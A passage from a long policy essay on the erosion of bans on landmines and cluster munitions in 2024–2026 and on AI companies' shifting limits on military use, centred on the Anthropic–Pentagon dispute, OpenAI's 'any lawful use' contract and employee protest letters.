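The Biden administration then announced two transfers of anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, in November and December 2024, which seemed to reverse the 1992 US moratorium on exporting them, according to ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025). These transfers did more damage to a treaty than the cluster shells had, because Ukraine never joined the cluster munitions ban but belongs to the Mine Ban Treaty, which forbids its members to acquire such mines.

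Russia also seems to have received cluster munitions from an ally. In 2025 Ukrainian soldiers photographed an unexploded submunition with Korean markings, and campaigners later found evidence that North Korea had supplied Russia.

### American mine policy

The landmine rules for American forces have changed with every new president since Obama. Trump cancelled Obama's restrictions in 2020, and Biden restored most of them in 2022. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2025 Pete Hegseth, Trump's defense secretary, ordered a policy with no geographic limits. Under it, senior commanders decide when to use "non-persistent" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves after a set time. The Mine Ban Treaty prohibits these as well.

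In practice, the United States had followed much of the treaty for years. Abramson notes that American forces had used anti-personnel mines in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002, and that the country had made no new ones. This restraint was a matter of policy and habit, so Hegseth could remove the restrictions with a memo.

The reversal also shows the limits of what Bower calls rhetorical entrapment, which doesn't work on an administration that no longer shares the goal of giving up mines. In December 2025 the United States, which had abstained a year earlier, voted for the first time against the UN's annual resolution supporting the Convention on Cluster Munitions, according to Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026). Russia cast the only other vote against, and 138 states voted in favour.

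### An Israeli state company takes over

Elbit Systems bought IMI, Israel's last known manufacturer of cluster munitions. In October 2020, Elbit confirmed to PAX that it had stopped making IMI's M999 and everything else that the Convention on Cluster Munitions prohibits. Investor pressure seemed to have ended production in Israel, which had not joined the treaty.

But the US Army wanted to replace its old cluster shells, and it chose the Israeli design, renaming it the XM1208. In September 2025 the Pentagon signed a three-year contract for the shells, and Israel resumed production, according to Mines Action Canada's (2026) announcement of *Cluster Munition Monitor 2026*. The seller is Tomer, which the Israeli government owns, and the reported price is $210 million (Humanity & Inclusion's *HI Joins 36 Organizations to Urge the US to Stop the Purchase* (2026)).

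Each XM1208 releases nine submunitions, which narrowly meets the first of the treaty's five criteria. A member state still could not buy it, because Elbit had classed the M999 as a prohibited munition.

In this clear case of substitution, a listed company gave up the weapon, and within five years a state-owned company with no private shareholders was making it. Whether Elbit's exit delayed the American programme is unknown. The order ended a long pause in American buying. Human Rights Watch's *US* (2026) argues that the purchase weakens a stigma that has long benefited the United States, and notes that American forces had not used cluster munitions since 2009.

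### Hanwha sells its cluster munitions business

The South Korean conglomerate Hanwha found another way to satisfy investors. In 2007, Norway's Council on Ethics recommended excluding it from the country's government pension fund. More than a decade later, Hanwha had still not answered PAX's questions or promised to stop making cluster munitions, according to Stop Explosive Investments.

In July 2020 Hanwha announced that it would move its dispersed munitions business into a new company, Korea Defense Industry (KDI). According to Hwang's *Hanwha Co., Ltd. Spins Off Dispersed Munitions Business in Defense Sector*, Hanwha said the move would resolve uncertainty over international standards and cited the growing weight that investors gave to social and environmental criteria. Hanwha first planned to keep KDI as a subsidiary, but The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Dong-kwan Accelerates ESG Management*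 reported that it decided to sell because owning KDI would have put it at a disadvantage in overseas sales.

The buyer was a company set up mainly by the employees moving to KDI. In November 2020 it agreed to pay 7.8 billion won, then about $7 million, for 312,000 of KDI's 400,000 shares, according to Park's *Hanwha Co., Ltd. Sells Stake in Cluster Munitions Business (Comprehensive)*. Hanwha planned to give the remaining shares to the transferring employees, partly as consolation money. That price valued the whole business, which had about 220 staff, at about $9 million.

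The sale is good evidence of stigma, since Hanwha cited investors and international standards rather than a lack of orders. It is much weaker evidence that stigma reduces production, because the new owners kept the staff and expertise. A small, employee-owned company also has little reason to worry about whether a Norwegian pension fund will invest in it.

What KDI did next is harder to establish. ICBL-CMC's *Korea, Republic of* reports that South Korea's defence ministry said no company had made cluster munitions in 2020, so the production line may have been idle at the time of the sale. The ministry later confirmed that a defence contractor had made some in 2024, but would not disclose the types. Two South Korean companies had made cluster munitions in the past, so the contractor was not necessarily KDI.

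Something similar may have happened in Romania. The manufacturer AEROTEH told campaigners in 2023 that it had decided in 2008 to stay out of cluster munitions permanently. But the 2026 survey found evidence of new production there, presumably by another firm.

### Six withdrawals

Members of both treaties can leave on six months' notice. In March 2025, Lithuania became the first country to leave a humanitarian treaty banning an entire class of weapon.

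| State | Treaty | Notice filed | Took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Convention on Cluster Munitions | 6 September 2024 | 6 March 2025 |
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | Mine Ban Treaty | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | Mine Ban Treaty | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | Mine Ban Treaty | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

Lithuania, the first country to withdraw from the convention on cluster munitions, had never used, made or stockpiled them, so its withdrawal had little practical effect at the time. In 2015 it had been the lead co-sponsor of the first UN resolution supporting the convention. It filed its notice of withdrawal four days before the members' annual meeting, which it did not attend.

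More than 47 states expressed concern or regret, including NATO allies such as Britain, Canada, the Netherlands and Norway. The norm did fairly well if the test is whether a state's own allies criticise it. But Lithuania did not change its mind, and within a month of its exit all five governments had announced plans to leave the Mine Ban Treaty.

Members of the mine treaty reacted cautiously to five governments' withdrawals when they met in December 2025. Some delegations acknowledged those governments' security concerns, while others denied that any military value of mines could outweigh the harm. In their final report, members expressed "regret" and called the withdrawals a setback. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, objected that this wording was too weak.

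The withdrawals will probably lead to new production. Finland, Lithuania and Poland all plan to make mines, according to Abramson, and Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) reports that Poland and Finland intend to make millions. Companies in these countries will then have to choose between making mines for their own governments and staying off investors' exclusion lists, which will still cover mines. Almost no European manufacturer has faced that choice since the 1990s.

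### The security argument for leaving

The withdrawing governments argue that conditions have changed since they joined the treaties. Russia, which belongs to neither treaty, has launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine. These governments say that a ban binding only the likely victim protects nobody and helps the attacker. Lithuania added in its withdrawal notice that no other state in its region had followed it in joining the cluster munitions ban.

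Geography makes the problem worse because the Baltic states are small, with little room to retreat, and their armies might have to hold out until NATO reinforcements arrived. Mines can slow an advance or force it onto routes the defender has chosen. Cluster munitions let a few guns hit troops and vehicles spread over a wide area. Lithuania said that it needed "a full spectrum of defensive tools" and that cluster munitions were critical to both defence and deterrence.

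The governments also had a reason to withdraw from the Mine Ban Treaty before any attack. A state cannot leave the treaty in the middle of a war, and it needs time to buy or manufacture mines and train soldiers to use them.

Finally, the governments say they can use these weapons responsibly. They argue that they would have every reason to map and clear minefields, because they would be defending their own land and their own citizens would have to live with anything left behind. Lithuania promised to use advanced munitions with self-destruct features, follow the laws of war and clear unexploded ordnance.

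The arguments about timing and about Russia's freedom to use the weapons are hard to answer, but the military claim is weaker. Russian minefields helped to stop Ukraine's counteroffensive in the summer of 2023, which is better evidence that mines are effective than most of what Blagden found in earlier wars. But those minefields contained large numbers of anti-tank mines, which the treaty allows. By leaving the treaty, governments gain only the option of using anti-personnel mines, and they have not shown publicly how much difference those would make.

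Promises of responsible use also have a poor record. Armies made similar promises in the 1990s, and the M85 failed in Lebanon despite having a self-destruct device. Mark Hiznay, an editor of *Landmine Monitor*, warned that clearing mines after a war can take decades and enormous resources, according to Common Dreams' *Landmine Monitor Report* (2025). A government that expects to lose its independence may reasonably accept that burden, but it should weigh it when deciding whether to use the weapons.

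### Ukraine's attempted suspension

Ukraine could not leave in the same way because it was already at war. On 29 June 2025 it announced that it was abandoning the treaty, which The Star's *Landmine casualties hit a four-year high* (2025) describes as a withdrawal. But in July it formally notified the UN that it was suspending the treaty's operation. Ukraine argued that a state could do this during an international armed conflict (UN News' *Landmine casualties hit four-year high as treaty setbacks deepen* (2025)).

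The mine ban treaty has no provision for suspension. If members could suspend it whenever they were attacked, it would bind them only in peacetime, when a ban on using mines matters least. At the December 2025 meeting, which Ukraine did not attend, the other members rejected Ukraine's attempt to suspend the treaty and affirmed that its obligations still applied. Many of them were supporting Ukraine's defence at the time, which made the decision somewhat difficult diplomatically. They imposed no penalty and invited Ukraine to continue working within the treaty.

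Ukraine had been in breach before this. It missed its June 2010 deadline for destroying its stockpile, and signs grew in 2024 and 2025 that its forces were using anti-personnel mines. Social media posts suggested that Ukrainian companies and individuals were also making them. According to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), the 2026 edition of *Landmine Monitor* found that Ukraine had used mines.

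The norm therefore failed in its hardest case, when a member was under attack. But Ukraine did look for legal grounds for its actions, which suggests it still thought it had to justify them under the treaty.

### What the 2026 surveys found

*Cluster Munition Monitor 2026* appeared in September and *Landmine Monitor 2026* in November.

| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| People killed or injured by cluster munitions in the previous year | 314 | 1,063 |
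| States producing cluster munitions or reserving the right to | 17 | 18 |
| States with evidence of new cluster munition production | 4 | 9 |
| Members of the Convention on Cluster Munitions | 111 | 112 |
| People killed or injured by mines and explosive remnants in the previous year | 6,279 | 6,929 |
| Members of the Mine Ban Treaty | 166 | 162 |

The rise in cluster munition casualties comes mostly from the war in Ukraine. Ukraine accounted for at least 927 of the 1,063 casualties, and attacks caused 902 of those 927, according to Humanity & Inclusion's *2026 Monitor Warns of Growing Threats to Cluster Munition Ban* (2026). The overall total was the second-highest since the survey began. Incomplete records may exaggerate the increase, because nobody recorded the number of casualties for about 40 known attacks in Ukraine in 2024.

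Evidence of new production came from China, India, Israel, Myanmar, North Korea, Poland, Romania, Russia and South Korea. The list of 18 producers includes states that may not be producing any. Türkiye, for example, says that its production has ceased, according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *Draft Review Document on the implementation of the Lausanne Action Plan (2022-2026)* (2026). Ukraine is the only new entry, and it was added because researchers re-examined evidence of a missile test in 2019. The increase from four to nine states with evidence of new production is more worrying than the increase from 17 to 18 listed producers.

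Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine all used cluster munitions between mid-2025 and mid-2026. Iran fired them into Israel repeatedly in 2026, and Thailand used them against Cambodia in a border conflict. Campaigners could not confirm reports that Israel, the United States or both had used them in Iran.

Syria accounts for most of the rise in mine casualties in 2025. Casualties there rose by 587, from 1,015 to 1,602, as civilians returned home after the fall of the Assad government, while the worldwide total rose by 650. Myanmar had the most casualties of any country, with 1,891, but slightly fewer than the year before. The withdrawals from the Mine Ban Treaty cannot explain the rise, since the first three took effect four days before the end of the year.

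The 2025 edition reports that factory-made anti-personnel mines killed or injured 1,540 people in 2024, three times as many as in 2020 and the most since 2011. Improvised mines still caused more casualties, but casualties from factory-made mines are a better measure of the norm because treaties and company decisions have much more influence over those mines.

### What held

Nobody has confirmed that any state used, produced or transferred cluster munitions after joining the convention. Members have destroyed all the stocks they declared. Only six still keep live cluster munitions for research and training, and Germany has the most, with 50. No other state has withdrawn since Lithuania did, and Vanuatu joined in September 2025.

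Someone used cluster munitions in northern Mali in May 2026, but researchers could not establish who. Mali is a member of the Convention on Cluster Munitions, so if its own forces were responsible, this would be the first confirmed use by a member state.

The mine treaty has a weaker record because of Ukraine, but most of its achievements remain. By 2025, 94 of its members had finished destroying their stocks. Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga have joined since the start of 2025. Deminers destroyed 115,000 anti-personnel mines in 2025, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026).

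### Did the norms bind only states that felt safe?

Of the six NATO members that share a land border with Russia, only Norway still belongs to the Mine Ban Treaty. It is also the only one in the Convention on Cluster Munitions. This closely fits the sceptical view that governments gave up these weapons because they did not expect to need them. Finland had destroyed its mines despite the border, but it left the Mine Ban Treaty when the threat grew. Most of the states that have kept their commitments have not faced a comparable threat.

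Norway is a partial exception. It also borders Russia but has kept to both bans. However, the border is short and remote, and because Norway led the negotiations on cluster munitions, leaving would damage its reputation more than it would Estonia's.

The other view is that the norms still make violations more damaging to the violator, even when they fail to prevent them. The behaviour of governments outside the convention is good evidence for this. Myanmar, which has never joined, denied using cluster munitions, saying its weapons did not meet the convention's definition. Press reports have named Israel, Poland, Romania and Türkiye as possible suppliers of cluster munitions to Ukraine. None has admitted it, and some have angrily denied it. When South Korea's stand at a Paris arms fair displayed submunitions in June 2024, the organisers removed them because France is a member and its law bans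 promoting them.

Both views can be right about different states. Violating the norm has fairly small consequences, mainly criticism, awkward questions and some lost business. These consequences led Hanwha to part with a $9 million business and made several governments secretive, but they did not outweigh the fear of invasion in Lithuania or Finland, and it is doubtful whether any stigma could.

Defying the norm against mines may also be getting easier. In 2024 the Biden administration described its mine transfers as a "limited exception", which implied that a rule still existed. A year later Hegseth removed the geographic limits on American forces' use of mines.

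Bulgaria, a member of the convention, may soon be involved in a transfer itself. According to Handicap International, the State Department notified Congress in August 2026 of a plan to send Ukraine nearly 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Türkiye through private companies, some of them Bulgarian. If Bulgaria lets its companies handle the shipment, members will find it much harder to say that none of them has helped supply the weapon.

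## What AI and robotics companies have refused to do

Most companies that gave up mines and cluster munitions did so after decades of civilian casualties, and often when orders were already declining. Robotics and AI companies began making promises about autonomous weapons while such weapons were still rare. The Pentagon later became an eager buyer of AI, and two of the largest developers dropped or weakened their promises.

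### Pledges from 2014 to 2022

In August 2014 Clearpath Robotics, a Canadian maker of unmanned vehicles, promised not to build armed robots that take humans out of the decision to kill. It was apparently the first robotics company to do so. Its co-founder Ryan Gariepy wrote in an open letter that Clearpath had more to lose than most from supporting a ban, because it built robots for several armed forces and meant to continue. Clearpath made no weapons, so the promise did not affect its existing sales, but it ruled out an obvious way to expand.

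Google gave up a contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage as part of the targeting process. In 2018 several employees resigned over the work and thousands eventually signed a protest letter. Management resisted at first and then decided not to renew the contract, according to Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*. The contract was worth only a few million dollars, and Palantir took over the work, as The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal* notes. People still decided what to strike, so Maven was not an autonomous weapon. The employees objected to helping the military find targets at all, which is a much wider refusal than the one Anthropic made in 2026.

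In June 2018 Google published AI principles that ruled out weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly help others to injure them. Google said it would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and search and rescue. "Principal purpose" left the same kind of gap as "primarily designed" in the 1996 mine protocol, because injuring people is not the principal purpose of a general AI model, even if an army uses it for that. Still, Google dropped out of the competition for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract that October, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the principles.

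A month after Google published its principles, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, released the Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge. More than 160 companies and organisations and about 2,400 individuals promised not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. They argued that nobody should hand a machine the decision to take a human life. Google DeepMind and Elon Musk both signed. The pledge had no monitoring and no procedure for leaving, so a company could abandon it without anyone noticing, which a state could not do with the Mine Ban Treaty.

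In October 2022 six robot makers, including Boston Dynamics, Clearpath and the Chinese company Unitree, promised not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others to do so. The promise covered remote-controlled guns as well as autonomous ones. But the companies said they did not object to the technologies that governments already used for defence, and they promised to check customers' plans only "when possible". In May 2024 Chinese soldiers on a joint exercise with Cambodia displayed a robot dog with a rifle on its back, which observers identified as a Unitree model. Unitree may not have sold it to the army, since anyone can buy such a robot and bolt a gun to it. Suppliers of mine components had the same problem with distributors in the 1990s.

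### What lapsed

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" applications. OpenAI then removed those words but kept a rule against using its services to develop or use weapons. By the end of the year, it was working with Anduril, an American arms maker, on defences against drones.

In February 2025, Google removed the commitment not to pursue AI for weapons or surveillance from its AI principles, citing "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". The commitment had lasted six years and eight months. The revised principles refer to appropriate human oversight and international law, but no longer list any applications that Google will not pursue.

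In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of the paperwork, which The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting". Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told Biddle that Anthropic and OpenAI were still proclaiming firm red lines on autonomous weapons long after signing contracts to build "autonomous systems" for the military. This is a good reason to be cautious about the companies' public statements, but an autonomous system can be a program that sorts supply orders, so the phrase alone does not show that either company crossed its own line.

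The 2018 pledge was little more effective. Musk's xAI and Google, DeepMind's parent, have both accepted contracts that let the Pentagon use their models for any lawful purpose. Neither has clearly broken the pledge, because Musk signed as an individual and a general-purpose model is not a weapon. But the pledge evidently did not stop either company from giving up control over how the military uses its models.

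### Where five companies stand

| Company | Limit on autonomous weapons | Who interprets it | What the limit rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No use in fully autonomous weapons | Disputed between Anthropic and the Pentagon | Contract, terms of use, safeguards built into the model |
| OpenAI | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control | The government for law and policy, OpenAI for its own filters | Contract, filters, cloud-only deployment, cleared staff |
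| Google | Its AI "should not be used for" them without appropriate human oversight | The Pentagon, as Google has no veto | Statement of intent in the contract |
| Microsoft | Press accounts of its terms mention none beyond the law | The government | Contract |
| xAI | Press accounts of its terms mention none beyond the law | The government | Contract |

Anthropic has set the plainest limit. Its terms of use forbid customers to build autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans, and its dispute with the Pentagon began in autumn 2025, when officials who wanted to put Claude on an internal platform objected to that clause, according to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Pentagon can’t ban Anthropic’s AI models* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the company also built safeguards on both subjects into its models. A contract clause can be enforced only if someone notices a breach,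 whereas a model can decline a request immediately. But a model receives only the request, which may not show whether a list of vehicles is for a training exercise or for a drone that will attack them without human approval.

The Pentagon's main objection was about who would decide unclear cases. Officials thought it would be unworkable to argue over individual uses with Anthropic, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). Anthropic replied that it had never objected to a particular operation. Its limit also allows a great deal of military work. Biddle cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that US Central Command used Claude for "target identification" in the bombing of Iran, which the limit permits as long as people approve the strikes.

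Google's contract binds the Pentagon to very little, though it sounds similar to Anthropic's. The parties agree that the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" autonomous weapons, including target selection, without "appropriate human oversight and control". According to the Reuters account in The Jerusalem Post, the agreement also gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions and requires the company to help adjust its safety settings when the government asks. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Nolan that Google would have to remove a safeguard that interfered with a lawful use.

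Google has still turned down work more directly tied to weapons. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop technology for commanders to direct swarms of autonomous drones by voice. The company cited a lack of resources, but The Next Web reported that Bloomberg had seen records suggesting an internal ethics review was the reason. Google seems willing to sell the military a general model but not to build a weapon's controls itself. Because it gave the ethical reason only in private, its withdrawal added almost nothing to the stigma against autonomous weapons.

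Microsoft never made a promise like Google's. In October 2018, while Google was retreating from military work, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote that the company would keep supplying the armed forces and would argue for ethical rules while doing so. Nolan lists Microsoft among the companies that have accepted terms similar to OpenAI's and xAI's. In May, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including Microsoft, to supply its classified networks (DefenseScoop, 2026). The Decoder presumes that the other companies accepted the same usage terms as OpenAI. xAI had already accepted "all lawful purposes" before the dispute came to a head, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*.

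Even the permissive companies publicly endorse limits on autonomous weapons. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported that in April a Google spokesperson spoke of a "private and public sector consensus" against autonomous weaponry without appropriate human oversight. By the test that applies to governments, a company that feels obliged to affirm a standard concedes that the standard exists. But this standard has so little content that an official who believes approving a weapon once is appropriate oversight can sincerely endorse it.

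### How OpenAI accepted "any lawful use"

On 26 February 2026, when Anthropic was close to breaking with the Pentagon, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that OpenAI had the same red lines as Anthropic. The next day, OpenAI signed a contract for classified networks that included the "any lawful use" term Anthropic had rejected. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI sweeps in to ink deal with Pentagon*, found it unclear how OpenAI could have those red lines and also accept that term. The wording OpenAI then published in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) mostly explains how.

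The contract lets the department use the system "for all lawful purposes", except that the system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where the law, a regulation or department policy "requires human control". The exception therefore depends entirely on rules the government writes. Directive 3000.09 allows officials to approve weapons that attack without an operator. Once they have approved one, probably no policy "requires human control" of it, so the exception would no longer apply. Anthropic wanted a limit that applied even to lawful uses.

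Altman said the Pentagon already accepted these principles on surveillance and autonomous weapons and "reflects them in law and policy" (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Reaches Agreement With Pentagon to Deploy AI Models*, 2026). If he is right, a promise to follow the law is enough. Existing law does restrict Pentagon surveillance, although Anthropic thinks it leaves serious gaps. His claim is weaker for autonomous weapons, because American policy regulates them but does not prohibit them.

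The rules may also change. OpenAI maintains that its contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today", so a looser directive would not loosen the contract. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, conclude from Supreme Court precedent and the standard treatise on contracts that this reading appears to be wrong. The published text gives OpenAI some support, since the sentence about testing cites the directive by its date, 25 January 2023. But the sentence about human control refers only to what law and policy require, without a date. This difference could soon matter, because the directive is due for revision under Trump's June order.

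OpenAI relies more on engineering than on this clause. It runs the models on its own cloud servers, keeps control of the filters around them, and has staff with security clearances monitor their use. It does not install models on "edge" devices, meaning computers inside equipment such as drones, and argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model installed this way. A Google DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan agreed that today's large models are too big and slow to run on a drone.

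That is a real obstacle, but the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon does not depend on where the software runs. A model on a distant server could pick targets and send them by radio to drones that attack without further approval. Jamming would make this unreliable on a front line like Ukraine's, but much less so against an enemy without electronic warfare. Models small enough to run on a drone would remove the obstacle, unless OpenAI kept its rule against installing them there.

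OpenAI's method arguably protects better than Anthropic's, because a written ban does little if the supplier cannot see what the customer is doing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know whether Claude had played a part in an American airstrike that killed Iranian schoolchildren, according to Biddle. OpenAI can at least run its own filters and cut off service if the department breaks the contract.

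Outsiders cannot check how well these controls work. The "System Oversight" section of the contract that Biddle obtained is entirely blacked out. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes another version that called for models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was a draft and that it rejected the language. The Pentagon also denies that any active contract contains the phrase, although its lawyer had first confirmed the document as the signed version. The draft is reasonable evidence of what the Pentagon wanted, but it does not show what OpenAI agreed to. In a leaked memo, Amodei called OpenAI's deal "80% safety theater", but his company competes with OpenAI.

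Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon may have finally collapsed over surveillance rather than autonomous weapons. According to a summary of The Atlantic's *Inside Anthropic's Killer-Robot Dispute With the Pentagon*, the Pentagon had agreed to close loopholes on both subjects, but the deal failed because it insisted on using Claude to analyse bulk data about Americans. Emails released by a court give weapons a larger role. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic*, reports that Amodei held to both limits throughout while the Pentagon asked for "all lawful uses". The two accounts are compatible, since negotiators can settle one dispute and end talks over another. If the summary is right, the Pentagon may have been more flexible on autonomous weapons than its public statements suggested.

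### "Not reliable enough"

Anthropic set out its reasons on 26 February in Amodei's *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). The company rejected mass domestic surveillance as "incompatible with democratic values", but it objected to fully autonomous weapons on grounds of reliability. Amodei wrote that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that current AI systems "are simply not reliable enough" to power them. He said Anthropic would not knowingly sell a product that put American troops and civilians at risk. The company had offered to work with the department on research to make the systems more reliable, but the department had not accepted.

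Amodei added that without proper oversight these weapons could not be relied on to show the judgment of trained soldiers, and that they needed guardrails "which don't exist today". This objection sounds closer to a principle, but it too would no longer apply if someone built adequate guardrails. Amodei did not say that these must include a person who approves each attack.

Refusing on grounds of reliability has some advantages for a supplier. A company knows its product's faults better than the customer does, so it can refuse without claiming a right to make military policy. It is also harder to accuse of judging its customers' morals than Motorola was, since it is only warning that a machine will fail. The Pentagon can hardly dismiss the concern, because its own directive requires realistic testing.

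But a refusal on these grounds lapses once the weapons are reliable enough, and nobody has said how to tell when that is. Anthropic's statement did not specify an acceptable error rate or who should measure it. The Pentagon could run its own tests, classify the results and declare the problem solved. It has already dropped one reliability standard it set for itself, a 1 per cent limit on failures of cluster munitions.

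Harm can also stay the same when the error rate falls. Suppose an autonomous weapon picks the wrong target in 1 of every 100 attacks, or 10 times in 1,000 attacks. If engineers cut the rate to 1 in 10,000 and armies respond by launching 100,000 attacks, there are still 10 mistakes. A refusal based on reliability would have ended because each weapon was far safer, but as many people could die by mistake as before.

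A refusal based on principle still applies when the technology improves. The signers of the 2018 pledge objected to letting machines decide to kill, and better target recognition doesn't address that objection. Such a rule also gives outsiders the simpler question of whether a person made the decision. That is still hard to determine from a drone's wreckage, but it doesn't depend on test data that only the owner holds.

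However, companies have not kept principled promises especially well. Google's exclusion of weapons contained no condition about reliability, and the company deleted it once its commercial and political situation had changed. Although technical progress cannot make such a promise expire, a board can abandon it at any time. Anthropic has so far suffered more for its conditional refusal, which it maintained when the Pentagon threatened to designate it a supply chain risk and then did so. A judge ruled in August that the Pentagon had acted illegally (Huamani, 2026).

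The earlier bans relied on both kinds of argument. Blagden's study of mines and the evidence on the M85 were about performance. They undermined the case for the weapons, which helped campaigners win rules with no exception for better mines and only a narrow one for submunitions. Where diplomats considered only performance, as in the 1996 mine protocol, they just gave armies a reason to buy newer mines. Anthropic's reasoning on its own leads towards a similar rule, one that would allow a weapon to be used once it had been thoroughly tested.

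A norm therefore needs a principled reason to last, even if the refusal that starts it has none. Campaigners and legislators have some time to establish that a person must decide, but only until the models improve. If they don't, Anthropic's refusal could even help supporters of autonomous weapons. When a company known for caution announces that its models are ready, people will take the announcement as proof that other companies' models are safe too. Fast Company's *Anthropic's autonomous weapons stance could prove out of step with modern war* expects autonomous systems to become normal in warfare, which would leave campaigners and legislators even less time.

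### What employees did

Many employees at rival companies wanted their employers to refuse too. On 26 February more than 100 Google AI employees wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for limits like Anthropic's. Separately, staff at Google and OpenAI began signing an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging both companies to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance and for "autonomously killing people without human oversight".

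| Date in 2026 | Google | OpenAI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February | More than 160 | More than 40 | More than 200 |
| Between 26 and 28 February | Almost 400 | The remainder | More than 450 |
| 28 February | 573 | 93 | 666 |
| 10 March | Not separated | Not separated | Nearly 900 |

The figures come, in order, from Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*, the blog post *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026), and Nolan's *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (2026). TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* later put the total at almost a thousand. Organisers verified that signers were employees but let them stay anonymous in public.

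The letter's signers believed the Pentagon was using each company's fear that the other would give in, a tactic that could work only while neither knew the other's position. A company that refuses alone loses the contract to a rival. The letter was meant to make it possible for companies to refuse together, which would leave the customer with no obvious replacement. It came too late for OpenAI, which signed its contract the day after the letter began to circulate.

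OpenAI's head of hardware and robotics, Caitlin Kalinowski, resigned over the deal after little more than a year in the job. She said that surveillance without judicial oversight and "lethal autonomy without human authorization" deserved more deliberation than they got. In March, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Dean, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

Google's staff tried again in April, when the company was negotiating its own classified contract. More than 600 of them, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Classified networks have no connection to the internet, so Google cannot see what the military does with its models there. The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse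 classified military work* reports that the staff concluded "trust us" would be the only safeguard. So they asked Google to turn down all classified work, which went further than the February letter. Google confirmed the deal the next day.

A much smaller share of employees signed the April letter than the Maven letter. About 4,000 people signed in 2018, nearly 5 per cent of the roughly 85,000 employees at Google's parent, Alphabet. The April letter eventually drew about a thousand signatures, or half of 1 per cent of a workforce of nearly 200,000. These percentages somewhat understate the protest, because the signers included senior AI researchers whom Google would find hard to replace.

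Laura Nolan, a former Google employee who resigned over Maven, gave *Fortune* several reasons why staff now have less influence. Layoffs have made people more cautious, and managers hope AI will replace some engineers. Google also closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after 2018, which made it harder to organise. About a third of the April signers asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation. One DeepMind researcher said many colleagues did not know the contract existed, since the company had never clearly announced it.

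Google also had more reason to agree in 2026 than it had in 2018, when it could satisfy its staff by giving up a contract worth a few million dollars. By 2026, its competitors had accepted the Pentagon's terms, and the one company that refused had been through a public fight with the government. Employees might have lost this time even with the numbers and mailing lists they had in 2018.

Staff dissent and a customer boycott had some effect on OpenAI. Altman conceded that the company's deal had looked "sloppy and opportunistic", and on 2 March OpenAI announced stronger contract language. The additions prohibit deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through data bought from commercial brokers, but OpenAI announced no change to the clause on autonomous weapons.

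## Whether a refusal keeps the technology from the military

When Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon became public in early 2026, Claude was the only AI model available on the military's classified systems, Axios reported. This put Anthropic in a strong position, especially as the Pentagon was soon relying on Claude in a war with Iran. Anthropic wanted to withhold only two uses, but the Pentagon decided to remove Claude altogether. The case is therefore a fair test of how fast a military can replace a supplier it depends on.

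### Seven months to replace Claude

In early March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a finding that excludes a supplier's product from military systems. Trump gave the military six months to phase Claude out. Anthropic did not try to exploit the military's dependence on Claude. Amodei spoke of a "smooth transition" and said that troops should not lose important tools during major combat, according to Fortune (2026).

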